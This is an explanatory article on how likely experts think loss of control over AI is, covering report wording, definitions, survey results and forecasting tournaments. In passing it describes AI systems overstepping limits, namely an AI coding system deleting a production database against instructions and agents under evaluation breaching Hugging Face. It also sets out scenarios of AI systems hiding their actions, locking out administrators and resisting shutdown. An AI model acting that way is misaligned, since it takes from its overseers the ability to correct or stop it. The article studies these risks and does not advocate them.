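# How likely is loss of control over AI? Expert disagreement and the argument from severity

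## What loss of control means, and how likelihood differs from severity

Loss of control over AI means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised this concern in the early days of computing. Experts still disagree widely about how likely it is. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), some consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others give it a modest likelihood but think it deserves attention because the harm could be so severe.

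Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the 96 experts who contributed to that report, which grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The report synthesises research and does not represent his own opinions. Of the three views, the modest-likelihood view is peculiar because someone who holds it can agree with the sceptics that humans will probably stay in control, and still want the research that the pessimists want. The reasoning starts from how bad the outcome would be, and requires only that its probability not be too small.

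### How the wording changed between 2024 and 2026

The report has appeared in three editions, and each describes expert opinion differently. The interim edition of May 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), refers to "low-likelihood risks" that deserve consideration because of their severity. In the January 2025 edition, "modest" replaced "low". In the February 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe only two camps: experts who find loss of control implausible, and experts who find it likely enough to merit attention given how severe it could be. The second camp would include both a person who puts the probability at 5% and a person who puts it at 60%.

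These differences in wording don't show that expert opinion shifted, because none of the three editions bases its description on a count of experts or attaches a number to "low", "modest" or "likely". The 2024 edition attributes its vagueness to the lack of an agreed method for assessing the likelihood. The role of severity did change. In the 2024 and 2025 editions, it was specifically the reason that people who thought loss of control unlikely gave for taking it seriously. In the 2026 edition, it is part of the case made by everyone outside the sceptical camp, and Bengio and colleagues describe the risk as one of "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". All three editions also treat the AI systems of their day as too weak to cause loss of control, so the dispute is about future systems.

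The definition of loss of control also changed. In 2024 it meant that society could no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human oversight), even when they were clearly causing harm. In 2025 it meant that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 chapter on the subject replaces that phrase with the condition that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, although that edition's executive summary keeps the older phrase.

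The change in wording matters because "no clear path" describes what people can see at the time, and a path may turn up later. If engineers could stop a runaway system only by switching off a large part of the world's data centres for a month, that would plainly count as loss of control under the 2026 definition, but it is arguable under the 2025 one. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that the 2025 wording leaves open whether a very difficult and costly recovery still counts. Anyone who estimates the probability of loss of control is using one of these definitions, usually without saying which.

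### Active and passive loss

In active loss of control, an AI system undermines human control, for instance by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. It might do so because someone designed or instructed it to. The more common worry is misalignment, a system's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society.

In passive loss of control, people hand over decisions to AI systems until they no longer direct what happens, even though no system resists them. According to Bengio, this could happen if the systems' decisions become too opaque, complex or fast for useful oversight, or if people trust the systems so much that they stop checking. Psychologists have documented this excessive trust in users of much simpler machines and call it automation bias. Competition also encourages companies to hand over decisions, since a company that insists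 on human review of every decision may fall behind a rival that does not.

Most research has focused on unintended active loss, and both full editions concentrate on active loss. The 2026 edition sets passive loss aside in a footnote and covers part of it under "human autonomy". The opinions in these reports are therefore mainly about active loss. An expert who finds active loss implausible would count as a sceptic, even though they might well expect people to gradually become dependent on AI.

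Loss of control can also be fast or gradual, and this distinction is independent of the previous one. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) found that some researchers picture a quick, overt takeover ("decisive"), while others picture threats and weaknesses building up for years before control is lost ("accumulative"). Stix and colleagues call gradual loss a creeping problem because it may be hard to identify when control ended. This makes it awkward to forecast, since a forecast with a deadline needs an identifiable moment.

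### Degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to see how researchers describe loss of control in concrete terms. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions, but only 12 were detailed enough to estimate the economic damage. They plotted those 12 by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt once it is under way). From this they distinguished three degrees of loss of control.

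*Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. For example, an AI coding system wiped a company's production database even though its user had told it to change nothing. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion of damage, a threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment, adjusted for inflation. Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control proper.

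*Bounded loss of control* covers severe damage that people can eventually contain, perhaps with heavy losses. In one published scenario, an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports can barely operate. People eventually take the systems offline despite the AI's resistance, and recovery is slow.

*Strict loss of control* covers harm that is total and permanent, such as human extinction. All four scenarios in this class end in extinction. The other eight are bounded. None of the 12 is a deviation, because even the least costly would cost around $30 billion, some twenty times the threshold.

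The scheme helps prevent false alarms because it distinguishes a deleted database from a catastrophe. But Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both axes, so every scenario lies on the diagonal of their graph, which can't show a harm that is mild but permanent, or terrible but brief. Computer viruses, for example, have long spread almost irreversibly, as Bengio noted in 2024, and the internet has not collapsed. Stix and colleagues also left human disempowerment out of their study because its nature is so uncertain. Their degrees are best read as a scale of damage, and they give little help in judging whether anyone can regain control.

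### Outcomes that are easy to confuse

Five outcomes often pass under the one name "loss of control", or under the still looser "AI risk".

| Outcome | Control over the AI | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary loss | Returns | Harm may be slight or very great |
| Irrecoverable loss | Never returns | Harm may be slight or very great |
| Mass death | May or may not return | A large share of humanity dies |
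| Permanent disempowerment | Never returns | Most may live on, with no say over their future |
| Extinction | Nobody is left to regain it | Everyone dies |

A temporary loss of control may already have happened. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, before people stopped them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced an assessment of the incident by 40 experts convened by the United Nations. By their definition, people have lost control once they can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut off an autonomous AI system. This can include a failure that people later stop, whereas the definition in the February 2026 report excludes any failure that people can reverse without extreme cost. The difference is easy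 to miss because Bengio co-chairs the panel too. The panel neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

The outcomes in the table do not always occur together. An AI system might escalate a military conflict into mutual bombing that causes mass death, but the loss of control would not be irrecoverable if the survivors could then switch the system off. Humanity could also be permanently disempowered without anyone dying. The term "existential catastrophe" covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so it includes the worst kind of disempowerment. "P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability a person assigns to an existential catastrophe caused by AI, though people define the outcome differently.

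Public statements add to the confusion. In 2023, several hundred AI researchers and developers signed a one-sentence statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Bengio observed that it does not explicitly refer to loss of control. It also gives no probability, so readers cannot determine from a signature how likely the signer thinks extinction or loss of control is.

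Probabilities for these outcomes often nest inside one another, and an invented example shows what follows from that. Take two experts and three events, all before 2100: loss of control (L), at least a billion deaths as a result (M), and human extinction as a result of that (E). Extinction by this route requires all three, so its probability is a product, in which the upright bar means "given":

P(E) = P(L) × P(M | L) × P(E | M)

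| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 10% | 10% |
| At least a billion deaths, given loss of control | 50% | 20% |
| Extinction, given those deaths | 40% | 10% |
| Extinction by this route | 2% | 0.2% |

The two experts give the same probability of loss of control, but their probabilities of extinction differ tenfold. They differ by a factor of 2.5 at one later step and 4 at the next, and these multiply to 10. Agreement about extinction can likewise hide disagreement about the earlier steps. A third expert who put loss of control at 40%, a billion deaths at 25% given that, and extinction at 20% given those deaths would arrive at 2%, the same as Expert A, while thinking loss of control four times as likely.

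### Likelihood, severity and expected loss

Likelihood is the probability that an outcome occurs, and severity is how bad it would be if it did. Expected loss is the sum of each possible outcome's probability multiplied by its severity.

Expected loss = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Here p is the probability of an outcome and s is its severity. The outcomes must not overlap, or some of the harm is counted twice. Expert A's 10% chance of loss of control splits into 5% with no mass death, 3% with mass death short of extinction, and 2% with extinction. If severity is measured in deaths, with one billion for mass death and eight billion for extinction, the expected loss is 0.03 × 1 billion + 0.02 × 8 billion, or 190 million deaths. Extinction is the least likely of the three outcomes for Expert A, but it accounts for more than four fifths of that total. Expert B splits the same 10% into 8%, 1.8% and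 0.2%, which gives an expected loss of 34 million deaths.

Both experts think zero deaths is by far the most likely outcome. The figures of 190 million and 34 million deaths are expected losses, not predictions. An expected loss is used to compare risks, and it depends on which harms are counted. A count of deaths leaves out permanent disempowerment if everyone survives it. It also leaves out loss of control itself, which some people regard as a harm in its own right. Barrett and colleagues contrast that position with the more common view that loss of control is a hazard that may or may not lead to harm.

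The formula also shows how imprecise a word like "implausible" is. One person may use it for a chance of one in a hundred and another for one in a billion. If the outcome would kill eight billion people, the expected loss is 80 million lives at the first probability and eight at the second.

Numbers are better than words here, but only if the outcome and the period are specified. Suppose that the chance of loss of control is 0.5% in every year in which it has not yet happened. The same estimate then gives a chance of about 5% over ten years and about 31% over 75 years. In the main text of the 2025 edition of the reports, the three views concern active loss of control "in the next several years", but the corresponding sentences in the 2024 and 2026 editions give no period.

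A probability may also be conditional on someone building AI systems far more capable than today's. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will build such systems in the period, and a 20% chance of loss of control if they do. The expert's overall probability is then 10%, provided that weaker systems could not cause loss of control. Assumptions about safeguards matter just as much. Bengio traced some of the disagreement in 2024 to different expectations about what society will do to limit the risks and how well it will work. One expert may assume that safety work stays at its present level, while another may allow for the alarm and new laws that a serious incident would bring. Their estimates could differ widely even if they agreed on every fact about the technology.

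## What surveys of AI researchers report

In a series of surveys that began in 2016, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI will lead to human extinction or something about as bad. In a larger survey, only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. These results are compatible because the first is a probability and the second is a share of people. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about misinformation, which is already a problem.

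Few of these surveys mention loss of control. Most are about extinction, a catastrophe of a stated size, or general worries about AI, so the exact wording shown to respondents matters.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. At first it invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to about 20,000 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports 738 respondents in 2022 (17% of those contacted) and 2,778 in 2023 (15%). Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She writes there that the response rate was somewhat higher in 2016 and that the 2024 results are "coming soon".

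Every respondent answered a question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence on humanity. They assumed that it will exist at some point, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and divided 100% among five possible outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023, respondents gave the extremely bad outcome a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. The median was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. Opinions varied widely. In 2023, 42% of respondents gave this outcome less than 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%.

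The mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023, while the date by which respondents as a group saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. Respondents in 2023 therefore expected the technology much sooner but were not, on average, more pessimistic about its consequences.

Each respondent also received one of three versions of a second question, chosen at random. The general version concerned the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Another version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third kept the general wording and added a 100-year limit.

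The general version of the question had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 respondents. The version with the time limit also had a median of 5%, while the version about inability to control had a median of 10%, as it had in 2022. Only this last version could have a median of 10%, because 51% of the people who received it gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% for the general version and 41% for the version with the time limit.

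The mean for the general version is 16.2%, more than three times the median of 5%, because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. Using the mean, which weights every respondent's probability equally, therefore gives an expected loss more than three times as large as using the median, which reflects the typical researcher's view.

In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. Grace and colleagues also presented respondents with an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly advanced AI system would carry out a request to the letter, even if the person who made it wanted something else. A majority (54%) thought this was a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Many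 respondents evidently combine a modest probability estimate with support for more safety research, in line with the argument from severity, although their answers do not show whether severity was their reason.

### Why a narrower cause received a higher probability

Any extinction that results from an inability to control AI also results from advances in AI, so the narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one. Yet the median estimate for the narrower event was twice as high. AI Impacts assigned the two versions of the question at random, so differences of opinion between the two groups are unlikely to explain the gap.

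Part of the difference may be chance, magnified by round numbers. People tend to answer 5% or 10%, seldom 7%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of the respondents give 10% or more. In one group 47% did, and in the other 51%. With groups of this size, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the wording made no difference. But the same reversal occurred in 2022, in much smaller groups, which makes chance less convincing as the whole explanation.

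The wording could also have made the event easier to imagine, since an inability to control AI brings a familiar story to mind and "future AI advances" does not. Psychologists have found that people often judge a specific scenario more probable than a general one that includes it, an error known as the conjunction fallacy.

A third possibility is that some respondents took the inability to control AI as given and estimated only how likely it was to end in extinction or disempowerment. In the notation of the previous section, they would have estimated P(E | L) when the question was about the probability of both E and L. Their answers would overstate the probability that AI Impacts meant to measure.

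The published medians don't distinguish between these explanations, so it would be a mistake to quote 10% as researchers' probability of loss of control. If respondents read the question as intended, 10% would be a minimum, because people could lose control of AI without going extinct or being permanently disempowered.

In another part of the 2023 survey, relevant to active loss of control, respondents judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait for which the median answer was below an even chance. Opinions on all eleven varied widely.

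### Surveys about worries

University College London ran the larger survey in June and July 2024 (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server since 2020, including scientists from other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it. They analysed responses from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey.

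Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, placing each in up to three. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was at 3.4%.

How small the figure for existential risk looks depends partly on how finely the team divided the categories. "Alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate categories. Together with existential risk, they come to at most 8.4%, about the same as misinformation. The alignment and control category is arguably the most relevant of the three to loss of control. Karanam, the team member who did most of the sorting, acknowledged in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that more people worried about control or alignment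 than about existential risk. The article's subtitle is nonetheless "Our survey suggests not".

That conclusion goes further than the data, because someone who may name only one worry has to leave out all the others, however serious. The same pattern appeared in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, where respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Ranked by the share of people who chose "extreme concern", a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh, and powerful AI systems with the wrong goals reducing the role of humans in decisions came tenth. Yet more than 30% of respondents thought each of the eleven deserved at least substantial concern, and the same survey produced the 5% median for extinction or something similar. It is unclear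 from either survey whether people ranked scenarios by likelihood or by severity, an ambiguity that Grace and colleagues point out.

Respondents' main worries also varied with their beliefs about future technology. In the London survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which O'Donovan and colleagues left undefined, is inevitable. About 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

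In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) measured respondents' agreement with statements instead of asking them for probabilities. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and received 111 responses (about 10%). Two thirds of the respondents were academics and about 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from a Cambridge fellowship in which Field also took part.

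Among these respondents, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both. Agreeing with both is close to the modest-likelihood view Bengio describes.

Field also tested how well respondents knew the vocabulary of AI safety. One term was "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) Even the broader term "AI alignment problem" was unfamiliar to 33%.

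People who knew these ideas tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than humans), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks was only 0.23. Other factors could help produce that correlation, since safety researchers know the vocabulary from their jobs and people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Field's experiment also counts against the explanation. Respondents were randomly assigned to read one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article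 about AI, and opinions hardly changed in any group. However, reading a short passage is not the same as knowing a field, and only 87 people got past this part of the survey.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This result can't be converted into a probability of loss of control, since a person might want a slowdown because they think loss of control is likely, because they think it is unlikely but terrible, or because they worry about jobs.

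### Specialists in AI risk

The figures are higher among people who work on the risks of AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues consulted 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The experts needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The team invited some of them, and others nominated themselves or came through colleagues. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey.

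Saeri and colleagues sorted the dangers of AI into 24 categories, and each expert rated only those in which they claimed expertise. For each category, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and human rights. The experts did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which companies and governments make cost-effective efforts.

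One category was misalignment, in which 125 of the experts claimed expertise. On average, they gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual and a 9% chance with pragmatic mitigations. For "dangerous capabilities", a category that also includes harm from misaligned systems, the estimate fell from 21.5% to 12%.

These are high probabilities for five years, but they include catastrophes that involve no lasting loss of control. If misaligned trading systems destroyed $150 billion and their owners easily switched them off the next day, that would still be a catastrophe on the Delphi scale. The scale also puts a $100 billion loss at the same level as a threat to humanity's existence, so the 17% could consist mostly of financial disasters or mostly of something far worse. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

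The value of the mitigations is also uncertain. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description brief, so one expert may have imagined modest company policies and another strict regulation. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) explains that readers cannot add up the 24 categories to get an overall probability of catastrophe, because the categories overlap and one kind of failure may lead to another.

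The highest figures come from leaders in AI safety and related fields. In February 2026, before that year's Summit on Existential Security, attendees answered the question "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 who let their answers be published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

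The question did not mention AI, so the answers include the risk from nuclear war, pandemics and anything else that might destroy or disempower humanity. The attendees also disagreed about what disempowerment means. Some did not apply the term to a future in which AI systems are in charge but human preferences still shape what happens. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought would not necessarily make the future bad.

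The rise from 5% among AI researchers to 25% among safety leaders may reflect selection rather than greater knowledge. People rarely make a career of preventing an outcome they consider very unlikely, and a summit on existential security invites people who have made such a career. The AI Impacts data offer a better comparison because all the respondents came from the same pool of authors. Those who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities that were similar to the others' or somewhat higher, but not close to five times as high.

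### The dispute over method

Critics have focused on the AI Impacts surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation in 2023 after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents analyze the risks carefully before answering.

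The objection about the assumption applies to the question on long-run effects but not to the three versions of the extinction question, which do not ask respondents to assume that such machines will exist. A researcher who thinks such machines are impossible could answer 0%, yet the median answer to the general version was 5%. This is not fully independent confirmation, because respondents answered that version at the end of the survey, after already giving a probability for outcomes such as human extinction.

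Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. This criticism is fair for the general version of the question, but specifying a mechanism might not have lowered the estimates, since the one version that named a cause produced a higher median.

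O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for forecasts. They argue that this treats researchers as having privileged access to the future and hides their uncertainty. They prefer an open question because it lets respondents raise what matters to them. AI Impacts replies that policy already depends on guesses about the future, and that its results at least refute the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried. Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and does not claim that they are reliable. An open question is a good way to learn what concerns researchers, but it doesn't measure how likely they think an outcome is, which is what matters for the argument from severity.

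The effects of wording are a more serious problem, and Grace and colleagues document several in their own survey. They asked some respondents when machines will outperform humans at every task, and others when machines will be able to do every occupation. Although the two events are nearly the same, the first group gave a 50% chance by 2047 and the second by 2116. Karger and colleagues, who study forecasting, found a far larger effect in 2023 among college graduates without special expertise. Their estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X".

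If AI researchers are equally sensitive, their "5%" might mean little more than "unlikely". Grace doubts this, because someone with one chance in a million in mind would enter 0% or 1%, and confusion about small numbers would not explain the many answers of 10% and above. *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the more radical possibility that most machine-learning researchers have no such probability in mind until a survey requires one.

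About 85% of the people whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part, and those with strong fears about AI may have been more willing to respond than the rest. A modest difference in willingness would change the headline figure. Of those who responded, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. If researchers with that opinion were 1.4 times as likely to respond as the others, the median among everyone contacted would have been below 5%. Differences of this size do occur. Women, for example, responded at about two thirds of the average rate, and they expected less extreme outcomes in both directions.

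Grace gives several reasons to think that the bias is small:

- The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.
- Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have left in protest at the questions about extinction.
- Only about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.
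- Among those who had thought about these effects a little or very little, the median was also 5%.

The last point is the most persuasive. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to fill in a survey out of fear of it, so it is hard to believe that committed campaigners produced the 5%. A milder bias remains possible, and Grace accepts that some people, like Dietterich, decline because of their opinions. But some known differences in response rates would bias the results in the other direction. For example, researchers who earned their first degree in Asia responded less often than average but gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

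The London survey is more exposed to this problem. It had a response rate of about 4% and excluded a fifth of the completed responses. It also offered no payment, whereas AI Impacts offered its respondents $50. O'Donovan and colleagues expect some self-selection in their sample.

Some critics distrust AI Impacts because of its funders, which include Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned about existential risk from AI. Grace replies that money for such work is easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of the funding went to the payments meant to reduce bias.

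The remaining disagreement is about who counts as an expert. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, criticised AI Impacts for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that junior researchers are more likely to answer emailed survey invitations. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which reports an earlier survey of machine-learning researchers, offers some support for this suspicion. It found that those who responded had published less influential work, as measured by citations. In the AI Impacts data, however, seniority made little difference to the probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes.

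Who is surveyed probably matters more. Researchers who publish at machine-learning conferences know how the systems work but may never have studied how they could escape control. Risk specialists have studied this, but many chose the subject because it worried them. No sample avoids both problems, though forecasting panels try to avoid them by recruiting people for their record of accurate predictions.

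The table compares the main results. Only the rows on inability to control AI come close to measuring loss of control as a cause, and they count only cases that end in extinction or something as bad.

| Survey | Sample | Outcome | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Authors at two conferences | Extremely bad long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence, assuming it exists | No limit | Median 5% |
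| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 559 authors | Same | No limit | Median 5%, mean 14% |
| Same survey | 162 authors | Extinction or similar disempowerment from inability to control AI | No limit | Median 10% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,704 authors | Extremely bad long-run effect, as in 2016 | No limit | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| Same survey | 1,321 authors | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
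| Same survey | 661 authors | Same, from inability to control AI | No limit | Median 10% |
| Same survey | 655 authors | Same, from AI advances | 100 years | Median 5% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 3,718 authors | Greatest worry about AI | None | 3.4% name existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control |
| Field, 2025 | 111 researchers, engineers and students | Whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | None | 77% agree |
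| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | 125 of 272 risk experts | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or similar harm from misalignment | 2025–2030 | Mean about 17%, or 9% with mitigations |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |

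## What forecasting panels report

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people chosen for their record of accurate predictions, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts. In 2026, a larger panel of experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Their median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

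The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, ran both surveys and forecasting panels. A survey usually collects an opinion once, and respondents don't see each other's answers. On a forecasting panel, the organisers choose participants for their expertise or their forecasting record and ask them to write down their reasons. Some panels also let participants argue and revise their forecasts. The organisers include near-term questions alongside distant ones so that they can check later who was right.

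Forecasters who give similar numbers can hold very different beliefs, so their written reasons matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes forecasters who agreed about the direction of AI's effects but not about the causes. Some attributed the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to let companies earn far more without hiring.

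Panels can also reward accuracy, but this is hard for existential risk, partly because a forecaster who correctly predicts extinction can't be rewarded afterward. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on such forecasts comes slowly and that there are few good near-term proxies for the long-run outcome.

### The tournament of 2022

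The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, and the others worked on nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or long-run risks in general. Participants refined their forecasts and reasons in teams over four stages. The tournament has "persuasion" in its name because participants could win prizes for good written arguments.

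For forecasts about years after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. They scored higher the more accurate these predictions were. The institute could therefore reward people in 2022 for work on a question about 2100, although the reward was for predicting other people's opinions.

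Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the median forecasts for AI. "Catastrophe" means that more than 10% of humans die within five years, and "extinction" means that the population falls below 5,000.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
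| Extinction from AI | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction from AI | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

For 2100, the experts' median is nearly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives a rough chance that a catastrophe would end humanity: 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. It is rough because the median forecaster may be a different person on each question. So the two groups disagreed mostly about how likely AI was to kill a tenth of humanity, and much less about whether anyone would survive if it did.

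The tournament had only about 30 AI experts, all willing to spend months on existential risk. About 42% of its experts in all fields had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The selection problem in surveys of safety specialists probably affects the tournament too, but less severely.

Expectations about AI progress explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can cheaply replace human labour) arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who responded raised their estimate from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Even with that assumption, the superforecasters' estimate was lower than the experts' estimate without it.

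The superforecasters still wanted people to work on the problem. Asked to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, the superforecasters ended up putting nuclear weapons first and AI second. They thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but extinction from AI was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. These answers look like the modest-likelihood view in practice. Hadshar suggests instead that the superforecasters may have thought AI risk was underfunded compared with the other risks, which is a reason to fund it next whatever its severity.

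Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the original hope that subject experts and skilled forecasters would talk until they converged. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since a forecast about the distant future carries little risk of embarrassment. In support, they report that the strongest proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. The same people overestimated how high others' long-run forecasts would be.

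Participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, lower than the median for superforecasters as a whole, but that top fifth was only five people. The superforecasters scored highly because they were good at predicting one another, and they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. They are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 near-term questions that had answers by mid-2025.

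### Sceptics and concerned experts

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never heard the case for AI risk made well. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with a follow-up project designed to involve fewer people and much more contact between them. The institute published the project in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

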